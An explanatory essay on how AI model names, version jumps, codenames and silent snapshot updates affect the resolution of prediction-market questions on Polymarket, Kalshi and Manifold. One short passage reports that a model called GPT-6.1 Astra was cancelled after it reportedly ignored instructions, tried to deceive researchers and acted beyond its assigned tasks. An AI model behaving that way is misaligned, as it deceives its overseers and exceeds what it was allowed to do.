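OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, 46 days after GPT-4.5, the higher-numbered model it would replace in the API. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* announced that GPT-4.5 would be switched off there on 14 July because GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at much lower cost.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 each did better on some tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix real software, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% and GPT-4.5 scored 38.0%. GPT-4.5 scored slightly higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (69.5% against 66.3%), and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (90.8% against 90.2%). It also scored higher on OpenAI's internal test of following difficult instructions (54.0% against 49.1%).

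DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives* calls the release of GPT-4.1 after GPT-4.5 "an odd turn of version numbers" and describes GPT-4.1 as both a cheaper equivalent to GPT-4.5 and an update to GPT-4o. The number makes sense as a small step up from GPT-4o, on a branch that did not include GPT-4.5. But most questions about version numbers are written as if all models belonged to a single line.

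In April 2025, the answer to a forecasting question would have depended on which of three similar phrases it used. "The next GPT model after GPT-4.5" was GPT-4.1. "A GPT model numbered above 4.5" did not exist until GPT-5 came out almost four months later. "The successor to GPT-4.5" could have meant either model, since GPT-4.1 replaced it in the API and GPT-5 replaced it in ChatGPT.

### Names that never became products

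OpenAI skipped from o1 to o3 to avoid a clash with the name of the phone company O2. When a company skips a number, a question that requires that exact name is certain to resolve No, but a question that also accepts a successor can resolve based on the model with the next number. Other names disappeared because the model was late, disappointing or unsafe, or because the company reorganised its products.

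| Expected name | Source of the expectation | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Anthropic, in June 2024, for later that year | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
| Grok 3.5 | Elon Musk, in spring 2025 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
| DeepSeek R2 | Press reports in 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1, August 2025, with reasoning built in |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Google, in May 2026, for June | Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 |
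| GPT-6.1 Astra | Press reports, for October 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |

In May, Google made an unusually firm commitment to release Gemini 3.5 Pro the next month, and said the model was already in internal use. Mills (2026) reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also said in May that the next major model would come in June. The model that most people expected to be Gemini 3.5 Pro "never came out". A forecaster who treated the company's schedule as near certain would have scored very badly on any exact-name question.

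GPT-6.1 Astra is missing for a different reason, its reported behavior in internal tests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Sol, so a question about the release of "GPT-6.1" could have resolved Yes, while one about "GPT-6.1 Astra" could only resolve No.

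This list includes only names that failed, so it can't show how often announced names fail. But it does show that a company's statement about a future model's name deserves less confidence than its statement that a new model is coming.

If a product is never released, a question that gives its exact name and a deadline resolves No, but a question comparing it with another product is harder to settle. Manifold asked whether Claude 3.5 Opus would outscore GPT-5, but Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, so a No could have misled readers into thinking that Claude had lost. A skipped version can also make an exclusion clause unnecessary. Polymarket's Grok 4 question excluded "Grok 3.5 or similar", but xAI never released such a model.

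That question contained a worse mistake, which is still in the copy on Struct. It required the release to be "publicly announced by Anthropic", evidently a leftover from a question about Claude. Taken literally, this meant no Grok model could have qualified. Traders ignored the mistake, and the last trades put Yes at 99.9 cents.

### Google's numbers from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 4

Google's numbers were regular for two years. Then, in 2026, the steps became uneven and the models got new kinds of names.

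| Date | Model |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 |
| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 |
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, for selected partners |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen |

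In autumn 2025 a trader could expect from the four previous Gemini models that the next would be 3.0. Polymarket's questions on "Gemini 3.0" were among the most heavily traded on any model name. The question for 31 October drew $4 million and 4,289 traders, according to Struct, and the question for 30 November drew $6 million and 3,568 traders. Both counted a product named Gemini 3.0, or one that people recognised as following 2.0 as 2.0 had followed 1.0, but excluded "Gemini 2.5 or similar".

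Google called the model Gemini 3, without the ".0". A resolver who required the exact string "Gemini 3.0" might have hesitated, but the successor clause covered it. Nearly all the risk in these questions was about timing. The last trades Struct shows were close to No for October and close to Yes for November, which fits a November release.

Gemini 3.1 broke the pattern of whole and half numbers. Android Authority's *Gemini 3.5 Flash is here* (2026) dates Gemini 3 to November 2025 and 3.1 to February 2026. Google then went to 3.5, 3.6 and 4. The steps to 3.1 and 3.5 each took about three months, the step to 3.6 about nine weeks, and the step to 4 about ten weeks. Steps of 0.4 took hardly any longer than steps of 0.1, so the size of a step is of little use for predicting the wait.

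Version numbers also became a less reliable guide to release order. iClarified's *Google Introduces Gemini 3.6 Flash, Flash-Lite, and Flash Cyber* (2026) reports that Google launched 3.6 Flash on the same day as two new Flash variants numbered 3.5. In July, either 3.5 or 3.6 could therefore have been defended as "the latest Gemini".

Google added the names of chemical elements to its model names with Gemini 4. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Neon as a lower-cost model for complex coding and analysis. *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes Carbon as the model for complex projects and research. Neon has a higher atomic number than carbon, so the models are not obviously ranked by atomic number. A question about a particular Gemini 4 model has to name the element.

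### One release and three questions in May 2026

In the weeks before Google's annual developer conference, I/O, in May 2026, people found traces in Google's app and developer tools that pointed to an unreleased small model called Gemini 3.2 Flash. Polymarket had opened a question on Gemini 3.2 on 29 April, when it already had one on Gemini 3.5.

The rules in Polymarket's *Gemini 3.2 released by...?* counted a product with that name, or one that people recognised as a direct successor to 3.1, "similar to the progression from Gemini 3 to Gemini 3.1". They gave "Gemini 3.2/3.3/3.4, etc." as examples, in any variant, including the small Flash models. They excluded Gemini 4, models for images, video, music or robotics, and mere promotions of an existing preview. The "etc." left it unclear whether 3.5 was too big a step, but before the release a note on the page listed 3.5 to 3.9 as numbers that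 "would all count".

*Gemini 3.5 released by May 31?* on Accrue, another site that displays Polymarket markets, gives the rules for the other question. A model had to be named Gemini 3.5 or follow Gemini 3 as 2.5 had followed 2.0. A Gemini 4 or further models in the Gemini 3 series would not count. The writers had a half step in mind, so there was little basis for counting a Gemini 3.2.

The two questions could easily have resolved differently on the same model. If Google had labelled its new Flash model 3.2, holders of Yes shares on 3.5 would have got nothing. Around 13 May, traders expected roughly that. On Polymarket's *Gemini 3.5 released by...?*, they put the chance of a release at only 8% by 31 May, 11% by the end of June and 24% by the end of July.

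The price for a release by 31 July then rose 61.5 percentage points in 24 hours, to 86%, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. A few days later, still before the launch, Polymarket's *Gemini 3.5 publié par... ?*, the French version of the page, showed 72% for 31 May. Orrery does not give a cause for the rise, which could have been news about either the label or the date.

The 3.2 question helps to separate the two. Because of the note, any model with the name Gemini 3.5 would satisfy both questions, whereas a Gemini 3.2, 3.3 or 3.4 would satisfy only one. For the same deadline, the price on 3.5 should therefore never be above the price on 3.2. Shortly before the release, Polymarket's 3.2 question stood at 97% for 31 May. Dividing one price by the other gives

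0.72 / 0.97 ≈ 0.74

or about a 74% chance that, if Google released a qualifying model by the end of May, its number would be 3.5. The two prices may come from different days, so the result is rough. But a trader with both pages open could estimate the naming risk without any view on when the model would arrive.

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. Google's *Gemini 3.5* described it as the first model in a new family, available that day to everyone in the Gemini app and Google Search. Willison (2026) noted in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* that the model went straight to general availability without the usual preview stage.

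Orrery's *Will Gemini 3.2 be released on May 19?* lists that companion market, which had about $254,000 in trading, as resolved Yes, based on Polymarket's records. Google released nothing called Gemini 3.2 that day. Accrue lists the 3.5 market for 31 May as resolved but doesn't give the outcome. Under the rules it was almost certainly Yes, since the model had the right name and anyone could use it.

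Yes was the better reading of the "Gemini 3.2" rules even without the note, and with the note there was no real alternative. The examples in the rules ended in "etc.", and the only upper limit was Gemini 4, so stopping at 3.4 would have meant adding a limit. A trader who had bet against "Gemini 3.2" still had a reasonable complaint. Google presented 3.5 as "a major leap forward", while the rules compared a successor to the small step from 3 to 3.1, and Polymarket's own question on 3.5 compared that number to a much larger step.

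Polymarket also had questions on a "new Gemini flagship". In May, ClearMarket's *Will a new Gemini flagship be released by May 22, 2026?* showed a 0.1% chance for 22 May and 0.6% for 31 May. Traders evidently didn't expect Flash, Google's faster and cheaper tier, to count. Yet Google reported that 3.5 Flash beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, a higher-tier model, on demanding tests of coding and agentic work. Someone using the flagship question to judge whether Google would soon surpass its best public model could have concluded that this was almost impossible.

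### Grok 4.20 and the "4.7 or higher" rule

In early 2026, xAI's next expected model was Grok 4.20. As a decimal, 4.20 equals 4.2 and comes right after 4.1. In ordinary software numbering, the point separates two whole numbers, so 4.20 is the twentieth minor version and comes after 4.19. The number may also be a joke, since 420 is slang for cannabis and Musk has been making playful references to it for years.

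Accrue's *Grok 4.20 released on...?* covers a group of 16 Polymarket markets with about $220,000 in trading. A model counted if it was named Grok 4.20, or if people recognised it as following 4.1 as 4.1 had followed 4. "Grok 4.12 or similar" did not count. The comparison with 4 and 4.1 suggests reading 4.20 as a decimal, one step of 0.1 after 4.1. On that reading, a model named "Grok 4.2" would surely have qualified, although the rules don't mention it. The exclusion of 4.12 is consistent with reading the digits after the point either as a decimal or as a whole number, because 4.12 is less than 4.2 and 12 is less than 20.

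Grok 4.3 is higher than Grok 4.20 if the numbers are read as decimals, but lower if they are read as software versions. By the time of Struct's *Grok 4.4 released by...?*, xAI had reached 4.3, so its numbers fitted the decimal reading. That question had only $20 in trading. Under its rules, a Grok 4.5 or 4.6 would count as Grok 4.4, as would specialised or cheaper variants, but Grok 5 would not. Polymarket was now asking about any next step within the generation rather than one number, as it had with Gemini 3.2.

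| Polymarket question | Step used as the model | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.5 | Any model, once GPT-5 is out |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Grok 2 to Grok 3 | Grok 4.0 | Grok 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.0, 2025 | Gemini 1.0 to 2.0 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 2.5 |
| Grok 4.20, 2026 | Grok 4 to 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.12 |
| Gemini 3.5, 2026 | Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 | Gemini 3.5 Pro | Gemini 4 |
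| Gemini 3.2, 2026 | Gemini 3 to 3.1 | Gemini 3.2 to 3.9 | Gemini 4 |
| Grok 4.4, 2026 | Grok 4 to 4.1 | Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 | Grok 5 |
| Grok 4.7+, 2026 | None | Grok 4.7 or higher, including Grok 5 | Grok 4.6 |

The last row shows the largest change. On 2 September 2026 Musk announced that Grok 4.7 would launch in about ten days, and Polymarket's *Next Grok Model (4.7+) released by...?* opened the next day. Although Musk had just used the name Grok 4.7, any new model qualified if its name or identifier included "Grok" and its version was 4.7 or higher. Fast and Heavy variants counted, and so did a Grok 5. Grok 4.6, released on 12 August, and separately numbered products such as Grok Imagine did not count.

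A threshold removes the need to decide whether one step resembles another. It also protects traders if a number is skipped, because the question still resolves Yes after a jump from 4.6 to 4.8 or 5. Under the Grok 4.4 wording, a jump to Grok 5 would have resolved the question No, even for people who had correctly expected a new model.

The rule still works only if version numbers rise. Under an equivalent rule for OpenAI in March 2025, "GPT-4.6 or higher", GPT-4.1 would not have counted, although it was newer than GPT-4.5 and replaced it in the API. OpenAI's o1 would not have met such a rule in 2024 because its name lacks "GPT" and its number was too low. Polymarket's rules also do not explain how to compare versions with two digits after the point. Grok 4.10, a plausible name after Grok 4.20, would be below the threshold if read as a decimal and above it if read as a software version.

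## One model under several names: Claude 5, Mythos and Fable

A threshold such as "4.7 or higher" only works on a name with a number in it. On 26 March 2026, a data leak revealed that Anthropic had an unreleased model named "Claude Mythos", which had no number. Forecasters were already betting on when "Claude 5" would appear, and nobody outside the company could be sure whether Mythos and Claude 5 were the same model. In June, Anthropic released a model that was relevant to forecasting questions about both Mythos and Claude 5, and named the public version Claude Fable 5.

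A model can have several names. Staff may use a codename before launch, which outsiders learn only from a leak or a remark, and the company may add a tier name and a version number at launch. People write forecasting questions about all of these names, so one release can resolve several questions at once, sometimes with different answers.

### From the leak to the release

Anthropic confirmed after the leak that it was testing the model with early-access customers. According to Octagon AI, a site that analyses Kalshi markets, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company ruled out a general release of the Preview because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, and instead gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Anthropic said it hoped to offer "Mythos-level capabilities" to everyone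 once it had strong enough safeguards.

The third name surfaced in early June, when people noticed an entry for "claude-fable-5" on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. A Manifold user opened the market *Claude Fable released by June 17?* (2026), which counted any model with "Claude Fable" in its name. Some traders already thought Fable was the public version of Mythos. One of them, who bet on No, doubted that Anthropic would release a "mythos-class model" to the public so soon. The market resolved Yes on 9 June, the day Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners.

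Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the version "with the safeguards lifted in some areas". The safeguards are separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check requests to Fable 5. If a request concerns cyberattacks or most topics in biology and chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so "Fable 5" is the name of a system with two models. Anthropic expected Opus 4.8 to answer in fewer than 5% of sessions, and considered Fable 5's performance in the rest effectively the same as Mythos 5's.

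Anthropic called Mythos 5 "an upgrade to Claude Mythos Preview", the April model, and said it was comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases and less than half the price. It also called Fable 5 a "Mythos-class" model and the Preview the first model of that class. In under three months, "Mythos" had gone from a leaked name to a brand for restricted products, and then to a label for a class that included Fable 5, which doesn't have the word in its name.

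### Two sets of rules for one release

Polymarket had markets on both Claude 5 and Mythos. The Mythos rules below are the original ones, as they appear in Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by…?*, part of the Struct site. Polymarket Explorer also has the Claude 5 rules.

| | "Claude 5" | "Claude Mythos" |
|---|---|---|
| Names that count | Claude 5, Claude 5.0 | Claude Mythos, with any suffix, such as 1, 5 or X |
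| Another name counts if | People recognise the model as a successor to Claude 4, as Claude 3 was to Claude 2 | Anthropic or a consensus of credible reporting confirms that it is the leaked model |
| Does not count | Claude 4.5 or similar | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, unless confirmed to be the leaked model |
| Access | General public, including an open beta or open waiting list | The same |

Both questions pair a name with a fallback. The fallback for Claude 5 is a successor test like the one used for GPT-5, while the fallback for Mythos is an identity test. The released model has to be a particular model that already existed in March, regardless of its quality.

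### Whether Fable 5 was Claude 5

No product was named exactly "Claude 5", but Anthropic had never sold a plain "Claude 4" either. The Claude 4 generation began in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so "Claude 4" in the rules had to mean a family. "Claude Fable 5" follows the same pattern of brand, tier and number.

The analogy in the rules also suggests that the unfamiliar name was no reason to reject Fable 5. Like Claude 3, which introduced the tier names Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, Fable 5 raised the whole number by one and introduced a tier name.

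A trader who wanted a No could have argued that Fable was the start of a separate line, since Opus 4.8 stayed in service at half Fable's price and Anthropic might have been planning an Opus 5 as the real successor. A similar argument kept o1 from counting as GPT-5, but it is weaker for Fable. OpenAI restarted its numbering with o1 and described it as an additional series, whereas Anthropic continued from 4 to 5 and sold Fable 5 as a general-purpose model. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, in *Behold Mythos!*, also called Opus 4.8 Anthropic's "previous flagship model", the kind of recognition the rules asked for.

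Traders on the Polymarket question with a 12 June deadline had few doubts after the release. A couple of trades worth less than $10 each went through at 88 and 89 cents, but the price soon returned to 99.9 cents.

Kalshi's version required "a model called Claude 5 or greater", according to *When will Anthropic release Claude 5?*, a page from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that also lists Kalshi markets. At one point before the release, Kalshi traders gave a 71% chance of such a model before 1 July. Octagon AI's record of past markets shows that Kalshi resolved its remaining Claude 5 contracts Yes on 9 June. The rules on Solflare mistakenly named OpenAI as the source for verifying Anthropic's release, much as Polymarket's Grok 4 rules had named Anthropic, but neither mistake made a difference.

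Forecasters on Manifold had been less confident. The market *Claude 5 (Anthropic) release date* allowed minor changes to the name, such as "Claude 5 Opus", and any other name for a model "generally expected to be called Claude 5". While its 1 June deadline was still open, the market showed only a 23% chance of a release before July. Fable 5 fits the first allowance better than the second. After the leak, many people expected Anthropic's next big model to be called Mythos, so it is hard to say which model they "generally expected" to be Claude 5.

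### Whether Fable 5 was the leaked model

The Mythos question was harder. Mythos 5 had the right name but was not public, and Fable 5 was public but had the wrong name. Under the original rules, a Yes depended on somebody confirming that Fable 5 was the model in the leak. The argument for that has three steps:

1. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.
2. Mythos 5 is the same model as Mythos Preview.
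3. Mythos Preview is the model in the leak.

Anthropic stated the first step. The third is very likely, since the Preview had the leaked name and appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic confirmed it was testing that model. The second step is the problem, because the argument needs every step to link identical models, and an upgraded model isn't identical to the original. Mythos 5's lower price and somewhat better performance also suggest that its weights differed from the Preview's.

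The "Mythos-class" label doesn't identify a single model, because Anthropic says the Preview also belonged to that class.

The case for Yes uses "model" more loosely, treating Mythos as one product line with several versions. The rules give this some support. They allowed a Mythos 1, a Mythos 5 or a Mythos X to count, so their writer evidently didn't mind which version came out.

Press coverage also helps, because a consensus of credible reporting could supply the confirmation. The rules linked to *Fortune*'s report of the leak, and *Fortune* also covered the June launch. Nolan (2026) used Anthropic's class label in the headline, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. But a caption on the article's picture of Claude Mythos said that Anthropic had at first "deemed the model too dangerous to release", as if the April and June models were the same. *Behold Mythos!*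 called Fable 5 a public version of Mythos 5 and said that both updated the Preview. Journalists agreed that the public now had a kind of Mythos, but this did not confirm that it was the model from March, and on the wording alone No was the better reading.

Polymarket avoided the problem for at least one deadline by changing the rule. The market in Polymarket Explorer's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* counted any model that had "Mythos" in its official name or that Anthropic officially described as "a 'Mythos-class' model or similar". Anthropic described Fable 5 that way in the first sentence of its announcement. Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026) lists the market as resolved Yes.

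There was probably no dispute. Orrery's price history for the market starts at midnight New York time on 9 June and stops at 3 p.m., two hours after the time on Nolan's article. Two hours is Polymarket's usual dispute window, and a challenge would have kept the market open longer. The late start suggests that Polymarket opened this market that day, when reports of a public "Mythos-class" model named Fable were already circulating.

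Polymarket Explorer's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 15, 2026?* shows that the market for 15 June still had the original wording and had drawn $804,000 in trading. After the release, Yes also traded at 99.9 cents in this market. One trader bought 6,000 No shares for about $6, which would have paid $6,000 if the resolver had counted only the leaked model.

A 0.1% chance looks too low for an argument that good, but traders were also betting on how Polymarket would treat a group of markets whose titles made them look identical. If the strict reading had won, Polymarket would have declared that a Mythos model came out by 9 June but not by 15 June. Few resolvers would want to defend that result, even though the difference in wording allowed it.

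### The opposite answer on Kalshi

Kalshi also had a market on Mythos, with a shorter rule. According to Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, Anthropic had to release "a model called Mythos" to the public, outside a closed beta. The release could count even if access required an expensive subscription. The rule had no fallback for a model with another name, so Fable 5 could not count.

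Many traders had not allowed for this. The prices below come from Solflare and Octagon AI and were not all recorded at the same time.

| Kalshi deadline | Before the announcement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2026 | 61% | 1% |
| 1 August 2026 | 92% | 10% |
| 1 January 2027 | 90% | 28% |

At 92%, traders were putting the combined risk of a delay or a wrong name at 8%. They were right about the timing. Nearly all of the 82-point fall came from the name and the restricted access to the product that had it.

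Some of them complained that Fable 5 was Mythos under another name and accused Kalshi of enforcing its rules arbitrarily to avoid paying, according to Octagon AI. Kalshi was plainly right on the text. Its decision was also consistent with its Yes on Claude 5, because "Claude Fable 5" contains "Claude" and "5" but not "Mythos".

Which platform was more useful depends on why somebody was asking. A software developer who wanted to know when the public would be able to use a model of this strength got the right date from Polymarket. After 9 June, Kalshi's price implied about a one in ten chance of such a model being available by August, when it was already on sale. Kalshi was more useful to somebody worried about a powerful hacking tool in public hands, because Fable 5's classifiers stopped it from making any progress on cyberattack tasks in Anthropic's tests, and only vetted partners had the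 version without those safeguards.

Kalshi went on to resolve the contracts for 15 June, 1 July, 1 August and 1 September No, according to Hari (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*. For the year-end contract, Hari separated the naming risk from the rest. With an 85% chance that Anthropic would launch another model of this tier before January, and a one-in-four chance that the public version would have the Mythos name,

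0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 0.21

or about 21%. In early September traders were offering to buy Yes at 15 cents and sell it at 24, so the estimate was inside the market's range. The one-in-four figure is a guess, but writing it down shows how much of the forecast depends on branding.

### Restoring "the same model"

Fable 5 was open to the public for only three days at first. Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to a notice written for Claude that Willison (2026) reproduced.

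The suspension did not affect the earlier markets, which were about whether a model would be released by a given date. A market on whether the public could use one on 15 June would have resolved to No.

Polymarket opened a new question on when US customers would get Fable 5 back. For a Yes, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?*, Anthropic had to restore "Claude Fable 5," listed in the rules as "also known as" Claude Mythos, or a model confirmed to be the same one it released on 9 June. Restrictions based on customers' nationality would not prevent a Yes.

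"The same model" is a better test here than it was in the question about the leak. The original model had been on sale, with a name, a date and published test results, so Anthropic could easily confirm a match. The test would also have covered the same weights returning under a new name or with stricter classifiers around them.

The "also known as" was less precise, because Anthropic used the two names for products with different safeguards and customers. The rules also accepted any public model named Claude Mythos, with "Claude Mythos X" as an example. Taken literally, they would have counted the launch of an entirely new Mythos model as restoring the old one. This caused no problem because Fable 5 itself came back. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?* shows Yes at 99 cents on 1 July, up about 75 cents from a day earlier.

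Polymarket had a separate question on Mythos 5, so it treated Fable and Mythos as two names for one model in one market and as two models in another. Orrery's *Will Claude Mythos 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* (2026) records that the market required only one US partner to regain access, and that it resolved Yes. The market's rules stated that Anthropic had released "Claude Mythos 5" to partners in April, but the model released then was Mythos Preview. The rules' writers had treated the Preview and its upgrade as the same model, and the Yes argument about the leak depended on doing the same.

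Metaculus' *What will be the access status of Claude Fable and Mythos* treats the two products separately, with options such as "Fable Open, Mythos Closed", so nobody has to decide whether they are the same model. The question is about access on 1 September specifically, so a suspension would affect the answer.

### The next "Mythos-class" model

After June, question writers stopped trying to identify a particular model. Polymarket's question on the "next Mythos-class model", as displayed by Polymarket Explorer, counted any public model that had "Mythos" in its official name or that Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class" or similar. The outcome depends on the company's own label, as in the "GPT-5-level" question about OpenAI, so Anthropic could release a stronger model as an Opus without the question resolving Yes.

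A related Polymarket question, about the first Claude Mythos model's score on a coding leaderboard, had a stricter naming rule. In Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos Arena debut*, a model without "Mythos" in its name could qualify only if Anthropic "officially and unambiguously" identified it as Mythos-class.

Kalshi's equivalent question counted models in Anthropic's Mythos tier, "including models branded 'Mythos' or 'Fable'", and excluded Fable 5 because it was already out. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to paying customers and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. Hari reports that Kalshi's open contracts on the next Mythos-class model resolved Yes that afternoon. Kalshi's older market on a public model "called Mythos" stayed open, and within an hour its year-end contract had traded between 13 and 39 cents while people worked out which product was which.

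Kalshi listed "Fable" by name, so its resolver did not have to decide whether Fable 5.1 counted as a Mythos-class model. Under Polymarket's wording, a resolver might have had to. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its newest Mythos-class model and said that Fable 5.1 was the same underlying model with safeguards, so a resolver could reasonably have applied the label to both.

Neither wording deals clearly with an old model that becomes public under its restricted name. If Anthropic had opened Mythos 5 to everyone in July, it would have counted under Kalshi's text, whose exclusion mentioned only Fable 5. Polymarket traders could have argued over whether a model the public had been using since June under another name was the "next" one. The issue never arose, because Anthropic kept the Mythos name for restricted products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model is also available only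 to vetted organisations.

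## One name over several models: updates without a new number

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released a new set of weights under a name already in use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and announced the upgrade with a list of improved test scores. After that, a forecasting question about "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" could refer to either of two models. The upgrade was also a possible answer to questions about Anthropic's next model, even though it had no new version number. In June 2026 Anthropic did the reverse, offering one underlying model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

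### Product names, aliases and snapshots

One product name, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, can cover several snapshots, which are fixed versions of the weights. Each snapshot has its own identifier, usually ending in a date. An alias is an identifier that points to one snapshot now and may point to another later.

Anthropic's documentation from early 2025 lists two snapshots under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 and claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, and an alias, claude-3-5-sonnet-latest, that pointed to the second. Anthropic's policy was to move such an alias to any newer snapshot, typically within a week of its release. A program that requested the alias would then get new weights without any change to its code, while one that requested the June snapshot would keep the June weights.

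On 27 March 2025, OpenAI released an improved GPT-4o in ChatGPT and switched its alias chatgpt-4o-latest to the new model. It said a dated version for developers would follow "in the coming weeks". Tests of chatgpt-4o-latest on 26 March and 28 March therefore used different models under the same name.

Outsiders can't always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped the dates with its 4.6 generation. A benchmark question therefore fixes the weights if it specifies claude-sonnet-4-6, but not if it specifies claude-sonnet-4-5.

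Even a snapshot fixes only the model's weights. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (which picks each word from the probabilities the model computes) can still change and slightly alter the model's behaviour.

### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The table combines the scores in Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) with two measures from *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* by Epoch AI, a research group that lists the snapshots as two separate models. TAU-bench tests how well a model uses software tools, SimpleBench tests reasoning, and Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into one number.

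| Measure | June 2024 snapshot | October 2024 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.4% | 49.0% |
| TAU-bench, retail tasks | 62.6% | 69.2% |
| TAU-bench, airline tasks | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| SimpleBench | 28% | 41% |
| Epoch's index | 130 | 133 |

The October update did not change the price or speed, but its gains were about as large as those of the June release, which had received a new number. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* compares the June snapshot with a Claude 3 model from February 2024, which scored 126 on the index and 24% on SimpleBench. The step from 3 to 3.5 added four points on each measure, while the October update added three points on the index and 13 on SimpleBench.

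The new snapshot was not better at everything. In *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, the blogger thezvi quotes a developer who spent eight hours getting it to order lunch. The developer found that agents built on the old snapshot had worked better, because the new one was much more reluctant to log into accounts or buy things. Some users objected to the word "upgrade", and one of them thought of the two snapshots as closely related "forks" with different personalities.

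The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that Anthropic had made a substantially different model without renaming it. Sam McAllister of Anthropic replied that the API used date-stamped names, so no developer would be switched without asking, and that another decimal would only have added to the confusion. That was a good answer for developers but less help to people who wanted to discuss the model or write a question about it, because they had to invent a name. Thezvi chose "3.5.1", while many others said "3.6".

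According to *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (Willison, 2025), Anthropic named its next model 3.7 on 24 February 2025 because users were already calling the October version "3.6". A question about the release of Claude 3.6 would have resolved No under an exact-name test, although many people believed they had been using it since October.

### Which snapshot a question meant

Suppose a question had asked in September 2024 whether Anthropic would release a new model by the end of October. The October snapshot supports Yes because it had new weights and a new identifier, and Anthropic's headline called it "a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet". But in the first sentence of the same announcement, Anthropic introduced "an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a new model, Claude 3.5 Haiku". This supports No, since Anthropic called only Haiku a new model there, and Haiku was not yet available. No is the slightly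 better answer if the question depends on the company's description, but Yes is clearly better if the question was meant to track technical progress.

Standard contract terms don't always cover model updates. Kalshi's template for release dates, *MODELRELEASE*, states that the model in a contract "refers to an AI model". It specifies who must have access but doesn't mention snapshots or updates, so any rule on them has to come from the individual contract.

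Manifold's *When will Claude 4 be released?* had more detailed rules. A first Claude 4 model would count if it surpassed Anthropic's previous best, and the question's writer would accept the company's description of it. If Anthropic stopped numbering its models, the writer would look for a "Claude 4 in spirit". The October upgrade could not qualify under either rule, because Anthropic still numbered its models and had not given this one a new number. A trader later remarked that the big new version everyone had heard rumours of "turned out to be 3.7".

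Benchmark questions are more exposed to updates that keep the same name. For example, someone writing a question in July 2024 about whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would reach 40% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year might have wanted to know how far better surrounding software could push a fixed model. The question would have resolved Yes on 22 October because Anthropic replaced the model. The June snapshot might never have reached 40%, but a resolver would have needed a reason in the question's text to insist on that snapshot.

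Dated identifiers solve this. Manifold's *Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.6 unavailable via Anthropic API* (2025) used the unofficial name in its title but gave both identifiers in full in its rules, so traders didn't have to work out what "3.6" meant. Anthropic had said it would withdraw the two snapshots on 22 October 2025, and the market would resolve Yes if neither worked the next day. Shortly before the deadline, Anthropic changed the date in its documentation to 29 October. A user reported that both snapshots still worked, and the market resolved No. A second Manifold market with the new date resolved Yes on 31 October.

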